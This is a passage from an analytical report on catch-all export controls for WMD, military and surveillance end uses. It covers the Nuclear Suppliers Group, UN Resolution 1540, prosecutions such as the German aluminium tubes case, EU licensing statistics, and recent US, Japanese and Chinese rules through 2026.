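The need for consensus limited what the regimes could adopt. At Göteborg the United States wanted the group's 40 members to make tougher IAEA inspections a condition of nuclear imports, and to bar exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without working plants. According to the Arms Control Association, both proposals failed. Argentina and Brazil had reservations about the inspection condition, and Russia wanted it to apply only to enrichment and reprocessing exports. The members did adopt the European catch-all proposal at the same meeting. States that already had such a law had to change little, and every member could apply the proposal in line with its "domestic licensing practices".

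Consensus also makes a weak text hard to fix. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) still contain the 2004 paragraph unchanged, including its narrow trigger.

Because the guidelines are not legally binding, a member that never wrote a catch-all into its law would break only a political promise, and the other members could complain but not take it to court. One advantage of this arrangement is that a government with a veto over a text is more likely to carry it out. Another is that a regime can change its rules at an annual meeting without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose general purpose criterion is legally binding, took more than four years after signature to come into force.

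Countries outside the nuclear group have complained that suppliers made rules for them without their participation and kept useful technology from them. The group replies in the IAEA circular that it has refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. That reply is less reassuring for catch-all refusals, because a foreign buyer can read the control list to see what needs a licence but cannot see the intelligence behind a decision to stop an order for ordinary valves.

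### Security Council Resolution 1540

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush called for a resolution requiring every state to outlaw WMD proliferation and adopt strict export controls. *Appendix 11A* of the 2007 yearbook from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes how the United States then negotiated the text with the Security Council's other permanent members, which annoyed many of the states left out. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on every UN member. Brockmann notes that it was the first resolution to require all states to have adequate export controls.

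Resolution 1540 mainly concerns terrorists and other non-state actors, but its paragraph on domestic controls covers proliferation in general. States must have "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, and on related services such as finance and transport. The list of required measures, quoted in the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, also includes "establishing end-user controls" and penalties for violations. The resolution does not define end-user controls. A state could comply by checking only the users of listed items, requiring for each item an end-user certificate in which the buyer identifies itself and promises not to pass the item on.

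The duty to control exports applies to "related materials". A note to the resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for WMD or their means of delivery and that are covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists. On a plain reading, this covers only listed items. A 950-hertz converter is on no control list, so a state could allow its export to an enrichment plant without breaching its duty to control related materials.

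The definition could arguably be read more widely, because it refers to items "covered" by treaties and arrangements. The general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical and precursor held for a prohibited purpose, scheduled or not. By April 2004 the Australia Group and missile guidelines also had catch-alls, which in a sense cover any item. The argument is fairly strong for chemicals, where it rests on a treaty that nearly every state has joined. It is weaker for equipment, because it would turn the voluntary guidelines of a few dozen states into a binding rule for everyone else, and the Council could have written "catch-all" if it had meant that. Even on control lists, the resolution only "calls upon" states to develop them when necessary.

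Resolution 1540 is best read as encouraging catch-alls without requiring them. The Security Council committee that monitors the resolution keeps a standard table for each country, with lines for a catch-all clause and for end-user controls. Governments filling in their entries can see which controls they lack, but the committee has no power to punish a state that leaves the catch-all line blank. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also promotes its guidelines, which include a catch-all, as a way to meet the resolution's requirements.

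Forty-nine states, about a quarter of the UN's 193 members, have made a political commitment to have a catch-all for at least one kind of weapon. They are the nuclear group's 48 participating governments and India, which is outside that group but belongs to the Australia Group and the missile regime. The number with a catch-all in law is harder to count and may be higher, since some countries outside the regimes, including Singapore and Malaysia, have adopted one. The United Nations' *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)*, a review of progress since 2011, found that states had passed more binding measures but that many still had gaps in their export controls. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022) reported.

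## What catch-all controls caught and missed after 2003

It is hard to tell how well catch-all controls work, because officials have no record when a manufacturer turns down an odd order for pumps or when a weapons programme gets its pumps unnoticed. The limited evidence comes from a few court cases, UN investigations of particular weapons programmes, and licensing statistics that governments collect mainly for other purposes.

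### The German aluminium tubes

The best-known success of a WMD catch-all began with an order for aluminium tubes. Optronic, a company in south-western Germany, agreed to supply tubes from a British manufacturer to a customer described in the shipping papers as part of the Chinese aircraft industry. German investigators came to believe that a North Korean state company had ordered them (OODA Loop, 2003) and that North Korea wanted them for gas centrifuges to enrich uranium.

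The tubes were not on the EU control list, but before the shipment Germany's licensing office, BAFA, told Optronic that the export needed a licence because of a suspected link to North Korea's nuclear programme. This notice was the European counterpart of an "is informed" letter. Optronic shipped 214 tubes without a licence in April 2003.

The freighter carrying the tubes was already at sea. Because it was French, Germany's foreign intelligence service tipped off the French authorities, and the tubes got no further than the Egyptian port of Damietta. Police arrested Optronic's head, Hans-Werner Truppel, on 9 April. Prosecutors also charged two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that the two had tried to conceal the shipment by declaring that the tubes were for China's aeronautics industry.

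The trial opened in Stuttgart that October. Truppel's lawyers asked the court to stop it, arguing that the authorities had entrapped him by first approving the shipment and only later objecting. The court dismissed the claim at once. In 2004 it convicted Truppel and sentenced him to four years in prison, out of a possible fifteen.

In this case, the catch-all covered goods that the list missed. But customs let the tubes leave Germany despite the notice. Intelligence officers found the ship, and France and Egypt helped stop it. The catch-all made the export a crime and probably made it easier for Germany to ask other governments for help. It is unclear how much the seizure set back North Korea. Experts quoted by DW thought that centrifuges built with the tubes could have produced about ten kilograms of enriched uranium within two years. Despite the seizure, North Korea found enough material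 to build an enrichment hall, which it showed in November 2010 to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The hall's staff said it held 2,000 centrifuges.

### Buying below the listed parameters

Weapons programmes were buying unlisted goods long before most governments had a catch-all. In 1978 Pakistan's enrichment programme, led by A. Q. Khan, ordered frequency converters from the British subsidiary of an American company. The stated customer was a textile mill, and British law did not require a licence for the converters. After the Labour MP Frank Allaun raised the matter in the House of Commons, the government added such converters to its control list, but some had already left the country. Pakistani buyers then looked for components and suppliers elsewhere.

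The invented 950-hertz converter used earlier is therefore close to a real case, except that in 1978 there was no parameter for the buyers to stay below. Once the supplier regimes had agreed and published detailed lists, a procurement officer could read exactly where control began. The UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran between 2010 and 2016 reported attempts to buy goods that fell just short of the listed values, often through front companies. A programme that buys lower-grade goods needs more units and may suffer more breakdowns.

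North Korea has used unlisted goods in its rockets. After a launch in December 2012, the South Korean navy recovered debris from the sea, and investigators found ordinary commercial parts from several countries. None of the foreign parts was on the missile regime's list. The UN panel on North Korea later tried to trace them through their manufacturers and the traders who had bought them. Most of these parts were too common to list, so they are better evidence of the limits of lists in general than of buyers choosing goods just below a control threshold.

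Another way around a list is to buy something unfinished. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, on the website exportcontrols.info, describes a German prosecution over a centrifuge part bound for Pakistan. The defence argued that the unfinished part was not a listed item. The court disagreed, citing a note that extended the list to components specially designed for listed products and finding that the part needed only a few more steps before use. This broad reading of the list meant the prosecution did not need a catch-all. It would not have covered a standard valve or a plain metal bar, because these are not specially designed for centrifuges.

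We can't tell from these sources how common below-threshold buying is. The panels depended on what governments chose to report, and governments mostly report the purchases they detect. A specification just under the limit also proves little by itself, since honest customers buy those products too. Less evidence has been available since Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024. Eleven states have since set up their own monitoring team, but it does not work for the Security Council.

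A catch-all can reach such a purchase only if the exporter or its government recognises it, and intermediaries make that harder. The European Commission's *Report on the EU Export Control Policy Review* (2016) describes chains of front companies that hide the end use and move goods through places with weak institutions. It mentions a count of nearly 300 export control violations by non-state actors supplying nuclear-related goods to Iran, and a 130 per cent rise in EU exports to major trans-shipment hubs such as the United Arab Emirates between 2004 and 2014. Most of that trade was surely legitimate, but the growing volume of ordinary cargo makes diverted goods harder to spot.

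The Khan network took this furthest in Malaysia, where a precision engineering company made thousands of centrifuge components for Libya. The company said it had a customer in Dubai and believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian police accepted that it had not known their purpose. Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports until 2010, but even a catch-all control based on the exporter's knowledge would not have required a deceived company to get a licence.

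### What licensing statistics can show

The European Commission publishes the number of dual-use exports that member states refuse. The figures below come from its yearly reports, chiefly *Implementation of Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2019) and *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2022 and 2026), except the 2021 figure, which comes from a news release (European Commission, 2025).

| Year | Refusals | Share of all EU exports to other countries, by value |
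|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 631 | 0.04% |
| 2020 | 559 | 0.03% |
| 2021 | 568 | about 0.01% |
| 2022 | 813 | 0.04% |
| 2024 | 487 | 0.01% |

The figures are not fully comparable from year to year. Britain stopped providing data after 2018, some member states collected incomplete data in the earlier years, and the Commission introduced a new method with the 2022 figures. One large contract can also swing the totals. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of refusals fell by two-fifths, while their value fell by about four-fifths, from €0.98 billion to €0.2 billion.

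Refusals are rare. In 2024 member states issued 18,549 individual licences, about 38 for every refusal. This is consistent with controls filtering a small part of trade, though it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the right sales were blocked.

None of this covers only the WMD catch-alls. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) attributes the 487 refusals to security risks in the end use, but officials examine the end use of listed goods too, so these are not all catch-all cases. The closest category in the yearly reports is "other/non-listed items". The Commission's report for 2022 puts it at €1.1 billion of individual authorisations, or 6 per cent by value. In 2024 it was €3.2 billion, or 9 per cent.

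That near-tripling suggests that officials now examine far more trade in unlisted goods, but the category counts only approvals, so it doesn't show how many sales the catch-alls stopped. It also mixes purposes, because the reporting definitions in Respectus' *EU*, an online copy of the annex, use "catch-all" for four articles of the regulation, which cover military uses, surveillance technology and national controls as well as WMD. The main report for 2024 gives no separate number of notices to exporters or of refusals under the WMD rule.

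British statistics have a similar problem. Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025) reports 600 refusals of standard individual licences in 2024, about double the yearly average of 304 from 2008 to 2023. The law firm links the refusals mainly to China and to new controls on military end use, so the jump does not indicate a surge in nuclear or chemical procurement.

Enforcement figures are just as ambiguous. EU member states reported 78 breaches of export control rules in 2020, 192 in 2023 and 270 in 2024. Penalties rose from 122 in 2023 to 144 in 2024. Exporters may have broken the rules more often, or officials may have looked harder, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought new sanctions. Authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits in 2024. Auditors can fairly easily spot a missing licence for a listed machine, but to find a catch-all offence they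 have to work out what the exporter knew about a customer.

These tables omit buyers who were deterred and buyers who evaded the controls. Rises and falls in refusals are therefore hard to interpret. A fall to zero, for example, could mean that smugglers had given up on European suppliers or that they had learned to order goods for which nobody applied for a licence.

### Proving what an exporter knew

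Catch-all violations are harder to prove than control-list violations because the prosecutor usually has to prove something about the exporter's state of mind, and companies seldom record that they are supplying a bomb programme. For goods on a control list, the prosecutor can prove that a licence was needed by having an expert measure them.

A prior notice from the government removes most of this difficulty. When the tubes case became public, prosecutors in Stuttgart called North Korea's role a hypothesis. Their spokesman, Eckhard Maak, said the offence did not depend on whether the purchaser was North Korean or Chinese, because the company had acted without permission either way, according to the Irish Examiner's *Germany investigates illegal aluminum deal*. The notice had made a licence mandatory for this shipment, so the exporter could not defend itself by saying it believed the story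 about aircraft.

A Japanese case from the same month was similar. Meishin, a small Tokyo trading company, wanted to sell power-supply units to North Korea. Japan's trade ministry told the company that the units, though unlisted, needed a licence because a weapons programme might use them. Meishin sent them towards Thailand instead, and Hong Kong customs stopped them on the way at Japan's request. In 2004 a Tokyo court convicted the company and its president, who received a suspended prison sentence. The government had again warned the exporter beforehand, and the detour through a third country made it hard to claim a misunderstanding.

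Without a notice, the customer's identity may be the best evidence. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in the United States to selling computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the first Soviet atomic bomb, and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million. The US rule required a licence if the seller had reason to know of a nuclear weapons use, and a computer company could hardly claim not to know what that laboratory did. But few weapons programmes buy under such a well-known name, and the prosecution would have been much harder if the computers had gone to an unknown trading company in Moscow.

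The US Supreme Court set out the general test for wilful blindness, deliberate ignorance that counts as knowledge, in the 2011 patent case Global-Tech v. SEB. The defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness is not enough. A sales manager who suspects that a customer works for an enrichment plant and tells a colleague to delete the end-use question from the order form comes close to meeting this test. A manager who never thought to ask probably does not meet it, even if most competitors would have asked. In German law, which separates awareness from suspicion, the exporter's private doubts may count for even less.

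A false end-use statement supports the exporter's claim to have been deceived if the buyer wrote it, but it is strong evidence of guilt if the exporter or its freight agent did, since an honest seller has no reason to invent a customer. Duane Morris' *Germany* (2024) describes a Stuttgart case in which two people exported 120,000 dual-use items to Russia, including parts of a kind used in the Orlan-10 drone. They ran invoices through Hong Kong and Turkey and had papers suggesting that some goods had gone to customers inside Germany. One received six years and nine months in prison. Because this was a sanctions case, prosecutors had to show that the goods were going to Russia. A catch-all prosecution based on the same invoices would also have had to connect the goods with a WMD programme.

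Intermediaries also split knowledge of a deal among several parties. The manufacturer may know what the product can do, the trader may know who the buyer is, and the shipping agent may know where the crate is really going, without any one of them knowing enough to break the law. In the tubes case, the British manufacturer was selling to a company in another EU country, an ordinary transaction with no apparent export from the EU.

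Notices avoid these problems only when the government knows more than the exporter, and its information often comes from a foreign intelligence service. DW expected experts from the German intelligence service and the IAEA to testify at the Stuttgart trial, but agencies that want to protect a source may not let their experts testify. The information can also be wrong, and an exporter that loses a sale because of a mistaken notice usually has no way to challenge it.

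### Uneven use and undercutting

Inside the EU, the most persistent complaint is that member states apply the same catch-all differently. The Commission's 2016 assessment drew on SIPRI and Ecorys' *Data and information collection for EU dual-use export control policy review* (2015), which surveyed companies, trade associations and licensing authorities. The Commission reported that about 14 per cent of surveyed companies said their government had refused them a licence and an exporter in another member state had then made an identical sale. The question covered all dual-use licences, not just those required under catch-alls, and a company may not know whether the other sale really was identical. But 60 per cent of industry associations also saw significant distortions between member states.

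The Commission singled out catch-alls because a government that decided to require a licence for an unlisted item did not have to tell the other governments. A French company could therefore receive a notice about a customer while its Spanish competitor, which had heard nothing, legally shipped the same unlisted valves. This happens a stage before the undercutting of refusals described in the previous section. There may be no refusal to share, because the French company may drop the sale as soon as it gets the notice.

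Member states mostly responded by improving communication. In 2018 their coordination group reviewed how each state used catch-alls, looked for common ground, and improved the encrypted system through which authorities notify refusals and consult one another. The 2021 regulation goes further than its predecessor by requiring a state that imposes a licence requirement on an unlisted item to give the others relevant information about the item and the end user, unless it considers the matter too sensitive. That exception will often apply when the licence requirement is based on intelligence. Brockmann notes that, outside the Union, members of the supplier regimes also tell one another about procurement attempts they have detected.

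Sharing information helps when a government doesn't know about a risk, but much less when two governments know the same facts and disagree. SIPRI (2021) traces some of the differences between member states to their political and economic ties with recipient countries. A state with a large machine-tool industry and friendly relations with the buyer's government may honestly judge the risk acceptable, and the regulation leaves that decision to the state.

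The EU also cannot stop suppliers outside its borders. China, which did not belong to all the supplier regimes, made €12.9 billion worth of machine tools a year by the Commission's figures, compared with €19.8 billion in the EU. The objection to the early American rules, that foreign competitors could fill the refused orders, therefore also applies to the EU.

### The burden on small firms

Large exporters surveyed for the Commission put the cost of complying with dual-use controls at up to €4 million a year. Small and medium-sized firms reported around €200,000, and often fewer than four full-time staff. Smaller firms probably pay much more relative to their size. If a small firm had sales of €10 million and a large one had sales of €4 billion, these costs would be 2 per cent of turnover for the small firm and up to 0.1 per cent for the large one. These amounts cover all dual-use controls,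 and nobody seems to have separated out the cost of the catch-alls.

Catch-alls may burden exporters differently from lists. A manufacturer can classify a pump once and rely on that classification until the list changes, but under a catch-all it has to assess the customer again for each order. A large company can pay for a database of suspect firms and a lawyer who reads Chinese company registers, while a workshop with thirty employees may have only its sales manager to do the checks. The Commission also recorded complaints that authorities told exporters little about how they applied the catch-alls.

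Governments use outreach to help exporters recognise suspicious orders. EU authorities and the Commission held or joined more than 180 events for industry in 2018, and member states reported 154 in 2024. Japan's trade ministry publishes a list of foreign organisations of concern, so a small exporter can at least check a customer's name against it. The event counts measure effort, but not whether small exporters attended or later recognised a suspicious order. The better argument for outreach is that an exporter that reports an odd enquiry may give officials their first lead, and they can then warn other suppliers.

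National export control authorities in the EU vary widely in their resources. In 2014 their budgets ranged from about €100,000 to €6 million, and surveyed licensing offices said they lacked staff and technical expertise. In 2018 a pool of experts run partly by the European Commission's research centre offered help with difficult technical questions, but it gave only ten opinions to six authorities. By 2024 the EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time officials administering the controls, an average of about fifteen per member state.

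### End-use checks

Officials can also check a buyer's story themselves, either from their desks before granting a licence or by visiting after delivery. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes Britain's desk checks. A licensing intelligence team makes additional checks. The Foreign Office consults embassies and outside sources, such as press reports and non-governmental organisations, and assesses the risk of diversion jointly with the Ministry of Defence. At the end of 2024, three of the Ministry of Defence's ten posts in the joint licensing unit were vacant.

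American officials need the host government's consent to make a visit abroad. The United States reached an understanding with China in 2004 that let them make such visits, but Chinese officials arrange the visits and can delay them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to its Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions, and after a further 60 days to the Entity List. The policy gives a company that wants American goods a reason to press its own government to allow the visit, though a military factory with other suppliers has less reason to do so.

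End-use checks suit large machines with serial numbers, because an inspector can return a year later and confirm that the same machine is still there. Even so, a visit by appointment shows little about what the factory made the week before. Valves, alloys and chemicals are harder to trace because they end up in other products. Unlisted goods are difficult to check for a more basic reason, which is that most leave without a licence and nobody has promised to show them to an inspector. An agency can pick out suspicious shipments from customs declarations, but these give only the exporter's account of the buyer and purpose, and the exporter may be lying or may have been deceived.

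## Extension to military, intelligence and surveillance uses

When governments extended catch-all controls from WMD to ordinary military use, they had to decide which countries' armed forces and which purchases to cover. Few states have a nuclear weapons programme, and most have promised never to start one, but nearly every state has an army that it may lawfully equip. Armies also buy many of the same lorries, laptops and machine tools as civilian customers.

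### Armed forces under embargo

In 2000 the European Union tied its military catch-all to arms embargoes. A government that refuses to sell tanks to a country has good reason to also refuse it the machine tools for making them. SIPRI's *Transfer controls and destruction* records that the Wassenaar Arrangement took a similar step in December 2003.

A statement in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) commits members to require a licence for unlisted dual-use items bound for an embargoed country if the authorities tell the exporter that the items are or may be for a military end use. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence. The embargo can be a binding UN Security Council embargo or a regional one that the member has accepted. Each member defines "military end-use" for itself, though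 a footnote suggests defining it as use together with an item on the member's military list.

EU law defines military end use more exactly. Article 4 of the 2021 regulation, as published by Respectus, lists three uses: building the item into listed military goods, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes them. For a country under embargo, the clause covers an unlisted diesel engine for an armoured car, an oscilloscope for testing missile electronics and steel blanks for a shell factory. It does not cover laptops for the general staff or ordinary lorries for moving troops.

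The regulation counts only embargoes that rest on a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The EU's restriction on arms sales to China comes from a 1989 declaration by European leaders, which is none of these. On the wording alone, it is doubtful that the clause applies to the Chinese army.

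In March 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, the Security Council adopted a military catch-all that binds every UN member. Resolution 2270 extended the arms embargo on North Korea to any item, except food and medicine, that the exporting state determines could directly contribute to the operational capabilities of North Korea's armed forces. The extension also exempts humanitarian supplies under certain conditions. Resolution 1540 had left it unclear whether states had to control unlisted goods, but Resolution 2270 explicitly required them to do so for North Korea. This duty depends on the state's judgement instead of the exporter's knowledge.

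Each state judges for itself whether an export would help the North Korean army, so a government that wants the trade can decide that a consignment of lorries would not. In December 2017 the UN Security Council banned whole categories of exports to North Korea by customs code, including industrial machinery and vehicles. A customs officer can apply a code without assessing what the goods would do for the army.

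### The US military and military-intelligence rules

In 2007 BIS added a military end-use rule, section 744.21 of the EAR, that applied only to China. It required a licence to export certain items on the US control list to China that otherwise needed none, if the exporter knew they were for a military end use. BIS extended the rule to Russia and Venezuela in 2014. LegalFix's *Section 744.21*, a copy of the text as it stood in 2019, shows that exporters had to consider both use and user for those two countries but only use for China. An American company could therefore sell these items to a Chinese naval hospital without a licence under this rule.

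In 2020 BIS extended the user test to China, added items to the list and broadened the definition of military end use. It told exporters to examine Chinese customers more carefully because of China's integration of civilian and military industry. That December it published a Military End-User List, which initially named 58 Chinese and 45 Russian organisations.

BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) then added a separate rule for military intelligence, section 744.22, which took effect on 16 March 2021. The comparison below draws on BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* and *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*.

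| | Military rule (744.21) | Military-intelligence rule (744.22) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled use | Incorporation into military goods, or anything that "supports or contributes to" their operation, upkeep, development or production | Incorporation into military goods, or their operation, upkeep, development or production, where the goods are meant to support a military-intelligence body |
| Controlled user | Armed forces, national guard, national police, government intelligence bodies outside the military, and anyone whose activities are intended to support a military end use | Intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces or national guard |
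| Countries | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela |
| Items | Belarus and Russia: everything subject to the EAR. The others: a special list | Everything subject to the EAR |
| "Is informed" paragraph | BIS may require a licence for any item if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion | The same, for military-intelligence use or diversion |
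| Licence policy | Presumption of denial; for Belarus and Russia, denial, except that officials consider basic food and medicine case by case | Presumption of denial |

The general part of the military rule is not strictly a catch-all for China. An American firm that knowingly sells unlisted office furniture to a Chinese air base needs no licence under it, but the same sale to a Russian air base does need one. BIS can still require a licence for the Chinese sale under the "is informed" paragraph, which covers any item and also applies to China.

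BIS warns that the Military End-User List is incomplete for customers inside the countries concerned, so an exporter has to decide for itself whether an unlisted customer in China is a military end user. For Chinese military end users based elsewhere, such as in Singapore, the list is complete and the exporter only has to check the customer's name against it.

The military-intelligence rule applies to a narrower group of users but to many more goods. It lists some of these users by name, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The 2021 rule also restricted what US persons may do for these organisations, even when no American goods are involved. BIS has since invoked the military-intelligence rule for AI training and AI models.

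BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed a new category of "military-support end users". The proposal would have controlled all goods for an army but only listed goods for companies that assist it. The text BIS publishes as current, last updated in December 2024, still puts armies and the companies that assist them in one definition.

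### Surveillance and public security in EU law

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners traced internet and telephone monitoring systems used by repressive governments to European suppliers. Some of this equipment was not on any control list, and its buyers were police forces and interior ministries, so neither the WMD catch-all nor the military catch-all covered it. Article 5 of the 2021 regulation added a catch-all for such equipment.

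The article covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The controlled uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law. A general data-analysis program that a secret police force uses against dissidents is probably outside the definition, because its developer did not design it for covert surveillance.

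Article 5 has the same triggers as Article 4, but adds that the exporter is aware "according to its due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter should have investigated. The Commission published guidelines on these checks in October 2024. Under the guidelines, "aware" means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, according to Mondaq's *EU's New Export Due Diligence Guidelines*.

That test is hard to meet for surveillance equipment. A company that sells a telephone interception system to an interior ministry knows that the police will listen to calls in secret, but police in democracies also do this, under a court's supervision. The company has to notify the authorities only if it knows that the ministry intends to use the system for repression, which the ministry is unlikely to disclose. Member states may add a duty to act on suspicion, as they can under Article 4.

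It is hard to tell how often governments have used Article 5, because the European Commission's figures combine listed and unlisted items. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, with 293 authorisations and 13 refusals. In 2023 there were 330 licences and 20 refusals. Of the 2024 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, which are on the EU list, so at most 87 could have involved unlisted items, and the true number is probably much smaller.

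The refusal rate was higher than for other dual-use goods, at one for every 23 licences compared with one for every 38. But companies may never apply if they expect a refusal, and they do not have to apply if they are unaware of any misuse. According to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*, Human Rights Watch also complains that the Commission's reporting guidelines separate the type of technology from the country of destination, so outsiders cannot easily tell which government bought which technology.

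Article 5 also lets member states turn a judgement about one sale into a rule for all exporters. If all 27 agree that essentially identical transactions should need a licence, the Commission publishes the item and, where appropriate, the destination. A single state with a surveillance industry to protect can therefore prevent publication.

Articles 9 and 10 give member states more freedom. Article 9 lets a government ban exports of any unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. It can do so through a national control list, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for advanced chip-making machines. Article 10 lets other member states use that list. A German firm needs a licence to export a machine that appears only on the Dutch list if the German authorities tell it that the machine is or may be intended for a use that threatens public security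 or human rights. The firm's own knowledge of such a use does not trigger the requirement. The Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

The regulation also deals with undercutting. Before licensing an unlisted item under Article 4 or 5, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale and, if so, consult that state. Unlike the Australia Group's no-undercut policy, this duty covers catch-all refusals. A member state may still approve the sale after consulting.

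### Japan's 2025 reform

Japan had a catch-all for conventional weapons from 2008, but it was much weaker than the country's WMD rule. Exporters had to assess the military use of unlisted goods only if the goods were going to a country under a UN arms embargo. For most other destinations, they needed a licence only if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry notified them.

The ministry's revised rules, in force since 9 October 2025, extend the exporter's duty to those other destinations, but only for a set of higher-risk goods. The exporter must consider both the use and the user of these goods. The ministry can also now issue notices about exports to the trusted countries it previously exempted from the catch-alls, if it suspects a buyer there will pass the goods on.

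The higher-risk list limits the work for small exporters, because only those selling listed goods, such as machine tools, have to investigate their customers. Exporters of other goods, such as office chairs, can wait for a notice from the ministry. However, a weapons manufacturer can look for useful goods that are not on the list, much as buyers look for goods below a technical threshold. Japan still depends on the ministry to discover such purchases in time.

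### China's catch-all and its military bans

Article 12 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, is a catch-all. An exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if it knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the items might endanger national security and interests, serve a WMD programme or be used for terrorism. "Should know" can cover a careless exporter, which the American definition of knowledge generally does not. "National security and interests" is also much vaguer than "nuclear end use" or even "military end use", so an exporter of ordinary pumps has little way of knowing which foreign customers might endanger China's interests until an official tells it.

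On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) applied a more specific purpose test to AI. Its Announcement 61 required licences for certain foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and chip-making equipment. The ministry would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users. It would review applications case by case when the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for memory chips with 256 or more layers, or for research and development of AI with potential military use.

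The notice defined advanced chips by technical parameters but AI only by its possible purpose. It gave no figure for training compute and did not explain what makes an AI system potentially military. Almost any capable general-purpose model could help a staff officer plan or a weapons engineer write code. Depending on how broadly the test was read, it would have required individual review of nearly every advanced AI laboratory or covered only projects with a defence contract.

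China has also banned dual-use exports to particular armed forces. Announcement 46 of December 2024 prohibited them for US military users and uses. A notice of 6 January 2026 prohibited them for Japanese military users and uses, and for all other uses that "contribute to Japan's military capabilities". The German law firm GvW expects this last category to affect nominally civilian work, such as government-funded research at universities (*China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military*, 2026). Foreign companies that pass Chinese-origin items to Japan in breach of the ban are also liable. The notice does not specify whether "dual-use items" means only those on China's control list, so it is unclear whether the ban is a true catch-all.

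On 24 February 2026, the ministry announced a ban on supplying 20 Japanese entities, including a shipbuilding arm of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (MOFCOM, 2026). It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify the end users or end uses of dual-use items they received. An exporter to a company on the watch list must submit a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. The usual time limit for a decision does not apply. Jiang and Xiong (2026), lawyers advising on Chinese trade rules, point out that the January and February measures apply at the same time, so a Japanese company on neither list may still fall under the January ban.

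### The suspended ownership rules

Under the US Affiliates Rule of September 2025, a company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more organisations on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or by certain sanctioned parties, would face the same restrictions as its owners. The rule added these owners' shares together, so it covered a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another, whatever the firm made. China's Announcement 61, published ten days later, contained a similar 50 per cent rule.

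Both governments suspended these measures in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. BIS has extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which was due to end on 9 November 2026. China extended its own suspension on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) covers the remaining extension, for minerals. The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

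| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US military and military-intelligence rules | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users and uses | In force |
| China's restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls, including the AI test | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
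| China's ban on dual-use exports to Japanese military users and uses | In force |

The truce left in place each side's controls on supplies to the other's armed forces. The United States suspended the extension of its controls to affiliates of listed companies, but an exporter that finds a listed company among its customer's owners should still treat this as a reason to ask questions.

### Purpose, nationality and ownership

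Critics of the military catch-alls argue that these rules claim to test the purpose of an export but actually test the customer's nationality or ownership. Any military catch-all has to name countries, because governments object only to particular armies. An arms embargo does this openly, and under the European clause, control then also depends on what the goods are for.

The American user test is harder to defend on this ground. For example, a Chinese shipyard that builds both ferries and frigates is a military end user because of its frigate work. An American supplier therefore needs a licence to send it covered electronics, even for a ferry, and the application faces a presumption of denial. A South Korean yard with the same mix of orders can buy the same electronics for the same purpose without a licence under this rule.

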